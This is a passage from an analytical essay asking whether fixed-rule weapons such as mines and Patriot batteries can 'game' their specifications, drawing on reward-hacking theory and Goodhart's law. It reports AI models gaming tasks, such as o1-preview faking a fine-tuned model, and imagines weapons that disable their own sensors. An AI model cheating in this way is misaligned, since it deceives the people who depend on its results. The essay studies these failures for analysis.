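If premise 1 is a complete definition, then a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is gaming its specification, because it has followed its rule and missed its purpose. A defender of the argument could accept this and point out that Midas's wish is no more sophisticated than a smoke alarm. But so broad a definition loses something that Krakovna and colleagues wanted to explain. They argue that even a slight misspecification becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. This does not happen with a mine, since making it more reliable while keeping the same threshold does not cause it to detonate under new kinds of vehicle.

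Premise 3 is true of many misfires if the relevant intent is that of someone who wanted to hit only military targets. "Unintended" can mean either unforeseen or unwelcome. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues put that move on the same spectrum as undesirable gaming and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Likewise, a mine laid for tanks might destroy an enemy fuel truck, a result its designer never considered but its user would welcome. What happened to the tractor near Kyivka was unintended only in the sense of unwelcome.

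The definition also requires that the behaviour miss the intended outcome. The CoastRunners boat missed it by circling instead of finishing the race. A minefield can stop an armoured column and kill a farmer in the same week, doing both what the army wanted and something the army did not want. For premise 3 to support the conclusion, the intended outcome has to include sparing everyone else. That reading is reasonable, and it is surely correct for the Patriot battery in Kuwait, whose users wanted it to stop missiles without shooting down their own aircraft.

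Premise 2 is where the argument fails. It treats the specification of an objective and the specification of a behaviour as the same thing.

### Objectives leave the means open

When designers write an engagement rule, they prescribe the action itself instead of giving the system an objective, which would specify a result and leave the means open.

An objective can leave open how a system meets it, as an experiment with a robot arm and Lego blocks shows. The researchers wanted the arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm could earn this reward by lifting the red block onto the blue one, which was fairly difficult, or by flipping the red block over so that its bottom face pointed upwards. It learned to flip the block. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red block's top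 face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one. These conditions would rule out flipping, but the arm would still have to work out how to meet them.

A mine's trigger rule specifies a response to every load that could press on the plate, so it is already a complete policy. The designer leaves no other behavior for the mine to find, and a more capable mine would follow the rule in the same way.

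In specification gaming, the system also does well at an objective that it could have done badly at while still working properly. An untrained CoastRunners agent, for example, may run without any fault and score almost nothing. A working mine can't do badly at its rule, because a mine that fails to explode under a load above its threshold is broken. Saying that a mine satisfied its specification therefore means only that it worked, which is equally true when a tank sets it off and when a dog walks over it safely.

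The two cases also differ in what the designers could not predict. The Lego researchers knew which objects were on the table but did not foresee what the arm would do with them. A mine's designer can predict what the mine will do under any load, but not who will drive over it in ten years. With a more open instruction, the weapon's behavior could again be a surprise. If a commander told an autonomous weapon to stop vehicles from crossing a bridge, it could attack the vehicles, block the road with a wreck or destroy the bridge, which the commander might have wanted to keep.

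One reply to this objection is that "engage whatever matches the profile" can itself be read as an objective, with success defined as applying force to a matching object. Engineers often describe simple devices in terms of goals, as when they say a thermostat tries to keep a room at 20 degrees. On this reading, the mine's goal is to explode under a heavy load. When the tractor sets it off, the mine meets that goal without destroying a tank, which looks like literal success without the intended outcome.

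A system that pursued that goal would do better on a busy road than in an empty field, so it would have a reason to move or to attract traffic. If rust stiffened its spring until the plate needed 400 kg to trigger, it would have a reason to compensate. A mine does none of this, so describing it as having a goal either predicts the same behaviour as the trigger rule or predicts behaviour that never occurs.

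The mine's failure is misspecification, and exploding under the tractor would not be a hack even if the mine did have this goal. The tractor really is a heavy load, and the mine destroys it by the method its designers expected it to use on a tank. The boat, by contrast, found a method its designers did not expect.

The reply also applies to far too much. In a footnote, the forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* considers assigning an implicit reward function to any training process and blaming every undesired behaviour on that reward. It rejects the idea as unnatural and "unhelpfully broad". Inventing a reward is even easier when there is no training process, because anyone can define a score that gives a machine one point for doing whatever it does. Every machine maximises such a score perfectly, so every misfire would count as gaming, and the term would no longer distinguish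 the boat from the smoke alarm.

The reply is right that the mine's history includes an objective, since a commander wanted to stop armour and a designer chose weight as a means to that end. But the designer built only the rule into the mine, not the objective. Whether choosing among possible triggers was itself a kind of search is a separate question about the design process.

### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

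The forum post's main proposal is to stop using "reward hacking" for two different phenomena, which it calls misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming. A weapon's behavior could qualify as one but not the other.

Misspecified-reward exploitation occurs when a model in training earns high reward through a strategy that its developers would have preferred not to reward. It is a property of the triple (*M*, *R*, *R′*), where *M* is the trained model, *R* is the reward function used to train it, and *R′* is the reward the developers had in mind. Behaviour alone is not enough to diagnose it. A boat might drive in circles because circling earned points during training, or because a programmer wrote the circle into its code.

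In task gaming, a model cheats on a task that somebody has stated to it, usually in a prompt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a program run faster without changing what it did. The program fine-tuned an AI model, which means it trained the model further for a particular purpose. After several failures, o1-preview rewrote the program to copy an existing model and add random noise to its weights, so that the copy looked fine-tuned. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models caught cheating showed awareness that users did not want them to cheat.

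METR calls it reward hacking when models cheat on its evaluations, but acknowledges that the usage is loose. In a footnote quoted in the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on these evaluations. It takes the cheating as evidence that they learned to cheat in training. The post's author replied that the cheating could have other causes, such as a model learning persistence from sound rewards and then applying it too widely.

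Each phenomenon can occur without the other. A model trained on human preferences may learn to flatter people because the preferences favour flattery, although nobody set it a task to cheat on. Training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it cheat at tasks even if cheating was never rewarded. In practice the two are often connected. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent.

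A hand-coded rule can neither exploit a reward function nor game a task. Nobody trained a TM-62 mine against a reward function, so there is no *R* to exploit. Task gaming requires a stated task and some measure of success that the system is aware of, and nobody gives the mine a task. The Patriot comes a little closer, since operators tell its software which types of object to intercept, but that instruction only selects among criteria that programmers have already written. The computer has no information about how anyone will judge the result, so it can't seek a good judgment by means its users would reject.

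NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating more loosely. It explained in November 2025 that when it evaluates AI models, it counts a solution as cheating if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. By this definition, the script that fills in missing summaries could count as cheating. NIST ignores what the model understood because an unintended solution can stop a test from measuring what its evaluators think it measures. That reason doesn't apply to the explosion in the field near Kyivka, because nobody was using it to measure anything. NIST's definition supports the view that gaming needs no bad intention, but it still presupposes a task and a grader.

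### A weapon that fires at fireworks

Writers on autonomous weapons sometimes use these terms without saying what kind of system they mean. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a response to a draft text from United Nations talks on such weapons, lists reward hacking and specification gaming as separate risks and gives an invented scenario for each.

In Colijn and Podar's reward-hacking scenario, a system must reduce enemy presence by minimizing the gunfire sounds it detects. It starts to attack anything loud, including construction sites and celebratory fireworks. The word "minimizing" suggests an optimizer. But they also write that the system attacks these targets because it interprets them as potential threats, and a fixed rule that misclassifies sounds could make the same mistake. Rewriting the scenario once with an optimizer and once with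 a fixed rule separates the two cases.

As a fixed trigger, the weapon has microphones and one rule, which is to fire at the source of any sound louder than, say, 120 decibels that rises as sharply as a gunshot. Fireworks fit this target profile, and a pile driver might too, so the weapon would fire at them. If its attacks lead to more shooting and the district gets louder, the weapon keeps following the same rule, because nobody gave it the goal of making the district quieter. The failure is misspecification because the rule describes enemy gunfire poorly.

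**As an optimizer.** The weapon has a score that drops each time its microphones record a gunshot, and it picks whichever action it expects to do most for the score. It attacks a fireworks display only if its detector counts fireworks as gunshots and the attack prevents more recorded bangs than the weapon's own firing adds. It could also find solutions that have nothing to do with loud objects:

| Situation | Fixed trigger | Optimizer |
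| --- | --- | --- |
| A fireworks display | Fires | Fires if that should lower the later count |
| Unlit fireworks in a warehouse | Does nothing | May destroy them in advance |
| A microphone in a noisy district | Does nothing | May disable it |
| A silent enemy patrol | Does nothing | May attack if it expects the patrol to shoot |

Colijn and Podar's example, an attack on fireworks, is weak evidence of gaming even when the weapon is an optimizer. The designers meant the weapon to silence sources of gunfire, and it is doing that to fireworks its detector has mislabelled as gunfire. Disabling the microphone would be a much clearer hack, because the count would fall while the enemy kept shooting.

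In the scenario that Colijn and Podar label specification gaming, a self-adapting weapon learns to prioritize logistics and infrastructure that it classifies as crucial to the enemy. Over time it moves on to civilian bridges and power plants, and a humanitarian crisis follows. Colijn and Podar, citing Rudner and Toner, define specification gaming as finding a loophole, but they never state the weapon's objective, so readers can't check whether it had a loophole. If the objective was to weaken the enemy's supply network, destroying bridges is a familiar way to do that and may succeed. In that case, the designers left out a limit on harm to civilians, and the weapon pursued the rest of what they wanted.

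This would be a clear case of gaming if the weapon's score counted supply trucks that failed to arrive and the weapon learned to jam the sensor that recorded arrivals. The score would then rise even though the enemy received every delivery. A fixed-logic weapon could not do this or what Colijn and Podar describe, because in both cases the weapon changes its own targeting after activation. It could destroy the same bridge only if the bridge matched the target profile that people had given the weapon from the start.

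## What the mathematics of reward hacking says about a single fixed rule

Most of the dispute over the verbal definitions is about whether gaming requires a search. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper on reward gaming, bases its definition on comparing policies in pairs, so it can be applied to a weapon without first deciding whether the weapon searches for anything.

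### When a proxy is hackable

The definition uses two scores for each policy: the average total of the proxy reward and the average total of the true reward, which measures what people actually want. It also needs a fixed environment and a policy set, meaning all the policies among which a choice or search could be made. A proxy is hackable relative to that set if switching from one policy in it to another would raise the proxy score and lower the true score. Write *J*₁ for the proxy score and *J*₂ for the true score. The proxy is hackable if the set contains policies *π* and *π′* such that

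*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π′*) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π′*).

Both inequalities are strict, so a tie on either score does not count.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a list of rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. Suppose each clean room is worth one point to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, at one point each. This proxy is incomplete but unhackable. A policy that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms. A lower-scoring policy can recover only one point by cleaning the kitchen, so it can tie on the true reward but not exceed it.

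A proxy that gives a point only for cleaning the attic is hackable. Cleaning just the attic scores one on this proxy, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores zero. On the true reward, cleaning the attic scores one and cleaning the other two rooms scores two.

Proxies can also go wrong by ignoring differences in value. Suppose a proxy gives one point for each room. If the attic's true value is 1, the bedroom's 1.5 and the kitchen's 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, two points to one, even though their combined true value is only 2.5.

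The result also depends on what the robot can do. If its battery lasts for only one room, the attic-only proxy becomes unhackable. All three rooms are worth the same to the owner, so the proxy can no longer rank a worse policy above a better one.

Adding policies can have the opposite effect. Suppose the proxy ignores only the kitchen, and the robot can leave some decisions to chance. If it cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, it averages half a point on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it gets zero on the proxy and one point on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher even though its true reward is lower. A proxy that was unhackable over the eight plans without chance becomes hackable when plans with chance are added.

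Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions by chance, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score.

The proof is simplest when the robot may pick a policy at random once at the start and keep it. If the two rewards never disagree, some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. Mixing these two in varying proportions produces every score in between. For any other policy, one mixture matches its score on the proxy and one matches its score on the true reward. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the rewards disagree. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for each policy, which means both rewards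 give the same ranking. The result still holds when we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that rarely act at random.

Finite policy sets are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues found that for any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that turns some, but not all, of the reward's preferences into ties and reverses none. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a condition missing from the original theorem. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. Two points always do, so a choice between two policies is an exception. If one is truly better, a proxy can only rank them correctly, score them equally or reverse them.

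### A policy set with one member

A fixed-logic weapon in operation has only one policy, so *π* and *π′* must be the same. A policy can't score lower than itself, so no proxy is hackable over a set containing only that policy. This is an inference from the definition, which Skalse and colleagues developed to study what happens when a search process optimizes a reward.

The inference holds however bad the rule is. A battery that fired at everything in the sky would have only one policy in its policy set, so no proxy would be hackable over that set. Unhackable here means only that following the proxy cannot lead to a worse policy.

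Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimize rewards must prevent hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling the optimization. A single fixed rule reduces that set to one policy. This prevents optimization from replacing a good policy with a bad one, but it does not improve the remaining policy.

The definition also needs a score for policies. A mine's target profile only sorts objects, so somebody would have to add a score, such as the number of vehicles destroyed.

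With a score of that kind, a single rule can produce numbers that look like hacking. Suppose a minefield destroys three tanks in a year when only armies use the road. Civilians then return, and the next year it destroys one tank and four cars. The proxy, the number of vehicles destroyed, has risen from three to five. If the true value counts one point for a tank and subtracts five for a car, it has fallen from 3 to −19. This is not hacking under the definition, which compares policies within one environment, because the traffic changed while the policy stayed the same.

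The policy set has one member only because the analyst draws its boundary around the weapon. Patriot crews could enter narrower criteria by hand, and programmers could have written different ones before the war. Anyone who could have chosen another rule had more than one policy available, and a proxy could be hackable over that larger set.

### Choosing between a broad rule and a narrow one

Suppose an air-defence programme has two candidate rules. In the same war, the broad rule would stop nine missiles and hit one friendly aircraft, while the narrow rule would stop eight missiles and hit none. The programme's proxy is the number of missiles stopped. The true value is that number minus five for each friendly aircraft hit.

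The broad rule scores 9 on the proxy, but its true value is 9 − 5 = 4. The narrow rule scores 8 on both. Switching from the narrow rule to the broad one raises the proxy and lowers the true value, so the proxy is hackable over the pair. It is not hackable over either rule alone. The risk of hacking arises in choosing the rule. A battery fielded with the broad rule will hit the aircraft whether the programme picked that rule for its high score or an engineer wrote it without considering an alternative.

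Researchers use the definition for sets as small as two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to a reference policy and an optimized one.

The result depends on how much the commander values an aircraft. If each aircraft lost subtracts *w* points, the broad rule is worth 9 − *w*, and the ranking reverses only if *w* is greater than 1. That is not a safe assumption in every war, since a missile that gets through can kill many people, as one did at Dhahran.

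Whether the proxy is hackable also depends on the number of missiles. Suppose the enemy fires 90 instead of nine, with the same friendly air traffic, and each rule stops the same share as before. The broad rule stops all 90 and is worth 85, while the narrow rule stops 80 and is worth 80. The broad rule is now better on both scores, so the proxy is no longer hackable over the pair. The two rules are worth the same at 45 missiles. A count of missiles stopped would be a better guide in a heavy missile attack than in the 2003 war.

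The programme could improve its proxy by subtracting two points for each friendly aircraft hit. This penalty still understates the harm, but it ranks the two rules correctly. The ranking goes wrong again if the programme adds a third, very narrow rule that stops five missiles and hits no friendly aircraft.

| Rule | Missiles stopped | Friendly aircraft hit | Improved proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
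| Broad | 9 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Narrow | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Very narrow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The improved proxy is hackable over these three rules because the broad rule scores higher than the very narrow one on the proxy (7 to 5) but lower on true value (4 to 5). Yet a programme that picked the rule with the highest proxy score would choose the narrow rule, which is also the best on true value. It would go wrong only if it already had the very narrow rule and the broad rule was the only available replacement. Skalse and colleagues make the same point generally, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

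### Worse than which reference?

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the pairwise test too strict because hardly any realistic proxy passes it. They also want to exclude rewards that nobody would call a proxy. A program that maximizes the exact opposite of what people want will produce a bad result, but it would be odd to say that it hacked a reasonable measure.

One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

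In one of their simulations, a program controlled a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The base policy imitated human driving. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was based on everyone's total commuting time. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds were correlated with shorter commutes. When the cars were optimized for average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast while drivers on the ramps did not move at all.

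Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in this simulation and four others, which involved pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for diabetics, a chatbot trained on a learned model of human preferences, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. They first optimized each proxy without restraint, then added a penalty for departing from the base policy's mix of situations and actions, a method called occupancy regularization. The table gives the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

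| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy optimized freely | Proxy optimized with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five simulations, optimization without the penalty did worse than the base policy, and optimization with it did better. The last column shows the best penalty strength tested. A designer who could not measure the true reward would have to estimate that strength.

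A weapon has no obvious equivalent of ordinary human driving. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the reference policy is a free parameter, so a policy can perform worse than a very good reference and still do no harm. They start instead from what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. They also review other references, including an agent that takes no action and one that always leaves the decision to a human.

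All of these references could be applied to air defence, and they give different answers for the broad rule, whose true value was 4. The broad rule is better than having no battery, which would be worth 0, but worse than the narrow rule, which was worth 8. It is also worse than a crew that decided every launch for itself, if that crew would stop six missiles and hit no friendly aircraft. Marklund and colleagues add that a single reference provides no scale for judging the size of a loss. Against a reference of 8, a rule worth 7.9 and a disastrous rule worth −100 both count as losses.

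A fixed rule can do worse than the reference policy without being a case of reward hacking. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles did worse than a reference policy of inaction, because they stopped no missiles and led to the shooting down of a Tornado jet. They would meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking only if somebody had optimized them for a proxy.

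Inaction also has a technical problem as a base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate the correlation from what happens under that policy, and a battery that never fires never stops a missile. A proxy that counts missiles stopped is therefore always zero, and the correlation between a constant and anything else is undefined. Inaction can still serve as a threshold for harm, but it can't be used to test whether the count was a reasonable proxy.

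Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the proxy and the true reward can diverge without limit in situations that a reference policy never reaches. They propose training a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the observed correlation. A weapon's designers would face this gap if every friendly aircraft in their trials answered its IFF challenge. The number of missiles stopped could track the true value perfectly in those trials, and the rule could still fire on the first friendly jet whose transponder failed.

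### Selecting high scores also selects error

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study it with a simple model:

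*M* = *G* + *ξ*

Here *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error, the amount by which the measure overstates or understates the goal. In the two-rule example, the broad rule's score of 9 combines a true value of 4 with an error of 5. The narrow rule's score of 8 contains no error, so choosing the rule with the higher score means choosing the one with the larger error.

This tends to happen whenever someone selects by score, because a candidate can reach the top by being good or by being overrated. How bad it gets depends on how common very large errors are. The table assumes that all the candidate rules are equally good, so their scores differ only by independent errors that average zero. It shows the average error of the highest-scoring rule, in standard deviations. Thin-tailed errors here follow the normal bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. Heavy-tailed errors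 follow a power law in which doubling the size of an error makes it roughly eight times rarer.

| Number of candidate rules | Error of the top scorer, thin tails | Error of the top scorer, heavy tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.9 |

With one candidate rule there is no selection, so the expected error is the average error. The rule may still be badly wrong, but nobody chose it because it was overrated.

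Real candidates also differ in quality, so selecting by score favours true value as well as error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed what happens when only candidates above a cut-off score are kept and the cut-off is raised. If the errors are independent of the goal and have thin enough tails, the average true value of the candidates kept continues to rise, without limit if the goal has no upper limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the goal, this average falls back to that of an unselected candidate, because a high enough score is then almost certainly the result of a very large error.

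El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that heavy-tailed errors can make strict selection harmful even when the measure correlates strongly with the goal. They roughly estimate that at a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

These results assume that the errors are independent of the goal, which is doubtful for weapons. Broadening a rule can stop more missiles but also hit more friendly aircraft, so the same change raises both the score and the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. When the goal and the error were both normally distributed and the goal varied more, selection still improved the goal. In one case where the error was heavy-tailed and depended on the goal, selection drove the goal to its minimum. These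 effects don't require an opponent, although Goodhart's law also has adversarial forms in which somebody manipulates the measure.

### Algorithms without machine learning

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the harmful form of Goodhart's law may apply, "even without machine learning", to essentially any algorithm that operates in a complex environment and modifies it. This seems to include fixed-logic weapons only if they meet that condition.

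El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that developers usually test an algorithm on fixed data, such as historical records. After deployment, the algorithm's outputs change the situations in which it is used next. They reason that this feedback could create a heavy-tailed gap between performance in testing and in use, even if the algorithm never learns from the new data. They call the discussion somewhat speculative, because the goal and the error are probably not independent in such cases and their theorems do not apply.

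El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the idea with a simulated recommender system that follows a short formula with one adjustable number. The system picks content, checks whether the user would prefer a higher or lower value, and adjusts its next choice. The user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the test underestimates this drift. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 values of the adjustable number. The test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8 across these values. However, the setting with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539.

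The recommender's formula is as fixed as a weapon's targeting rule, and no machine learning took place. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang still applied selection when they compared 100,000 versions and looked at the one with the highest test score. Because feedback made the test misleading, choosing by test score led to a bad result.

The hypothetical weapon that fires at any sharp sound above 120 decibels could meet the condition. Suppose its designers test it on recordings of a city, where its shots cannot affect the sounds that follow. In a real district, an attack may draw return fire, which sets off another attack. If the designers compared hundreds of thresholds and kept the one that did best on the recordings, Goodhart's law applies to their choice, and they may have selected a threshold that is unusually prone to this cycle. If they chose 120 decibels without comparing it with other thresholds,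 the weapon could start the same cycle, but the cause would be plain misspecification.

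## What counts as an optimizer, and where the search can take place

The sound-triggered weapon would run the same code whether its designers guessed its threshold or searched for it. Design-time search shapes a system before anyone fields it. Run-time search is carried out by the system itself while it operates. A weapon can involve either, both or neither. Looking for run-time search requires a test of whether a machine is an optimizer, and the tests researchers have proposed classify some ordinary weapons differently.

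### Why a bottle cap is not an optimizer

Under one simple test, a system optimizes for a goal if removing the system would set that goal back. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected that a bottle cap would pass because it helps keep water in the bottle, even though it is just a rigid object. The cap is a product of optimization, since somebody searched for a shape that would keep water in, but it doesn't optimize anything itself. A minefield also passes the test, since fewer tanks cross a field with mines in it.

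The test also excludes some real optimizers, as Filan points out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a ship has two identical fire-control computers, and the second takes over the moment the first fails. The first may be comparing thousands of possible shots, but removing it would not change how well the ship defends itself.

### Three accounts

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly within the system. A program that lists possible routes and keeps the shortest is an optimizer by this definition, but the bottle cap isn't, because it runs no algorithm. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a system is an optimizer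 in this sense, since two systems that always act alike may work differently inside.

On this account, one machine can also have two optimizers in its history. A training algorithm searches for neural network settings that score well. The resulting network may just react to its inputs, or it may itself have learned to search among plans. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective can differ from the one used in training. In their example, a program learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and an observer cannot tell which from its behaviour until it enters a maze with blue doors.

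*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead defines an optimizing system by its behaviour. The system tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Builders working on a house also qualify, because if a wall disappears overnight they put up another. Billiard balls in motion don't, because after a nudge they come to rest somewhere else. The bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because although it keeps water inside, water that gets out does not go back.

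In Flint's account, a system can optimize without running a search or having an explicit objective. He treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, and adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes it a stronger one.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents rather than optimizers. Roughly, an agent is a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse standing on ice in the middle of three squares. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

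0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Heading left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that had learned about the change from repeated trials would switch. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Thermostats are a borderline case of an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different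 environment, but the policy will not adapt once it is frozen.

Every weapon passes this test if we include the process that created it. Even a mine passes, because nobody would have laid mines to stop tanks if explosions repaired them. The verdicts below are for each system by itself, without that process.

### From a mine to a homing torpedo

The table applies the three accounts to a series of systems, beginning with the simplest. Several of the entries are open to argument.

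| System | Searches internally for a high score | Reaches a target state despite disturbance | Would adapt if its actions had other effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure mine | No | No | No |
| Homing torpedo | No | Yes | No |
| Threat ranker | Barely | Only if it keeps re-ranking | No |
| Weapon-to-target assignment program | Yes | Yes, if it keeps recalculating | Only to effects described in its inputs |
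| ALPHA air-combat controller | Unclear | Yes | Slightly |
| Frozen air-combat network | Unclear | Yes | No |
| EURISKO | Yes | Probably | Yes, once told of the change |

The mine's pressure plate is a weak optimizing system in Flint's sense, like the ball in the valley, because a spring pushes it back up after a light load has passed. But the target state is a raised plate, not a destroyed tank. If a tank turns off the road before reaching the mine, the mine does not correct for that.

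A homing torpedo does correct its course. A simple acoustic one has an underwater microphone on each side and steers towards the louder side. If the target ship turns, the torpedo turns after it, so a wide range of starting positions lead to the same end state, with the torpedo next to the source of the noise. That meets Flint's definition but not the one from Hubinger and colleagues, because the torpedo never compares possible courses. It also fails the test in *Discovering Agents*, because if a mechanic crossed the rudder connections, the torpedo would keep following the same rule and steer away from every ship it detected.

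Demski (2019) calls this disagreement *Selection vs Control*. A selection process scores several options and keeps the best, while a control process follows a single path and uses feedback to steer along it. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which he assumes steers by explicit formulas rather than by search, although he isn't sure about real missiles. He also objects to reserving the word "optimizer" for selection, because some systems that use only control, such as plants, achieve complicated ends in complicated surroundings.

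Whether specification gaming follows from optimization depends on what "optimization" means. Suppose the torpedo chases a ferry because its target profile is a loud propeller. This is the same misspecification as the mine's, and feedback makes the result worse because the ferry can't escape by turning. But the torpedo can only turn towards the louder side, so it can't find a method its designers hadn't thought of. A system can therefore be an optimizer in Flint's sense and still lack the ability to discover loopholes, which is what distinguished the CoastRunners boat from the mine.

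### Picking the highest of ten scores

A threat ranker is hand-written code that scores each radar track, for example by its speed, height and heading, and recommends the track with the highest score. Mathematicians call choosing the highest-scoring option "arg max". Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe it as the simplest model of optimization by an agent outside its environment.

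The ranker just about meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it goes through a set of possible outputs and picks the one that does best on an explicit score. But it needs only one pass through a short list, and Demski notes that a filter that runs once has a limited ability to optimize. Flint's test is harder for the ranker to pass. If it stores the best score so far and a fault overwrites that number with a false 99 halfway through, no later track can beat it. The ranking then stays wrong unless the ranker starts afresh every second, in which case it recovers on the next pass.

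Even a search this small has an effect that a pressure plate does not have. Suppose there are ten tracks in the sky. Each has a true threat level, which nobody can observe, and a score that differs from it by some error. Suppose also that the errors average zero.

| Track | True threat | Error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | −4 | 66 |
| B | 62 | +3 | 65 |
| C | 60 | −6 | 54 |
| D | 58 | +5 | 63 |
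| E | 55 | +1 | 56 |
| F | 55 | +14 | **69** |
| G | 52 | −8 | 44 |
| H | 50 | +6 | 56 |
| I | 48 | −7 | 41 |
| J | 45 | −4 | 41 |

The ranker picks F, which has the largest error of the ten tracks. F's true threat is slightly below the average of 55.5, and the most dangerous track, A, ranks second. The scores are unbiased on average, but the highest score is 14 points too high, which is consistent with the goal-plus-error model of Goodhart's law. A rule that fired at every track scoring above 60 would have hit A, B and D as well as F, whereas picking the maximum selects only F.

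Errors decide the outcome mainly when the true values are close. If A's true threat had been 85, it would have scored 81 and the ranker would have chosen correctly. The rule is also risky without a minimum score, because it would still rank one aircraft top if all ten in the sky were friendly.

The example complicates the argument that a fixed weapon has a policy set with only one member. The ranker has a single policy, to pick the target with the top score. But it applies that policy to ten possible targets, and moving from A to F raises the score from 66 to 69 while lowering the true threat from 70 to 55. If we treat the ten choices as the policy set for this one engagement, the score is hackable over that set.

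Specification gaming would still be too strong a term for the result. The ranker chose among tracks, as its designers built it to do. It did not create F's error or find a new way to score points.

### A hand-coded program that can game its score

A weapon-to-target assignment program decides which interceptors to fire at which targets. Suppose a battery has two interceptors left and faces one fast missile and two slow drones. An interceptor has a 30 percent chance of stopping the missile and a 90 percent chance of stopping a drone. The program's designers set it to maximize the expected number of targets destroyed. The missile would do ten times as much damage as a drone, but this score counts them equally.

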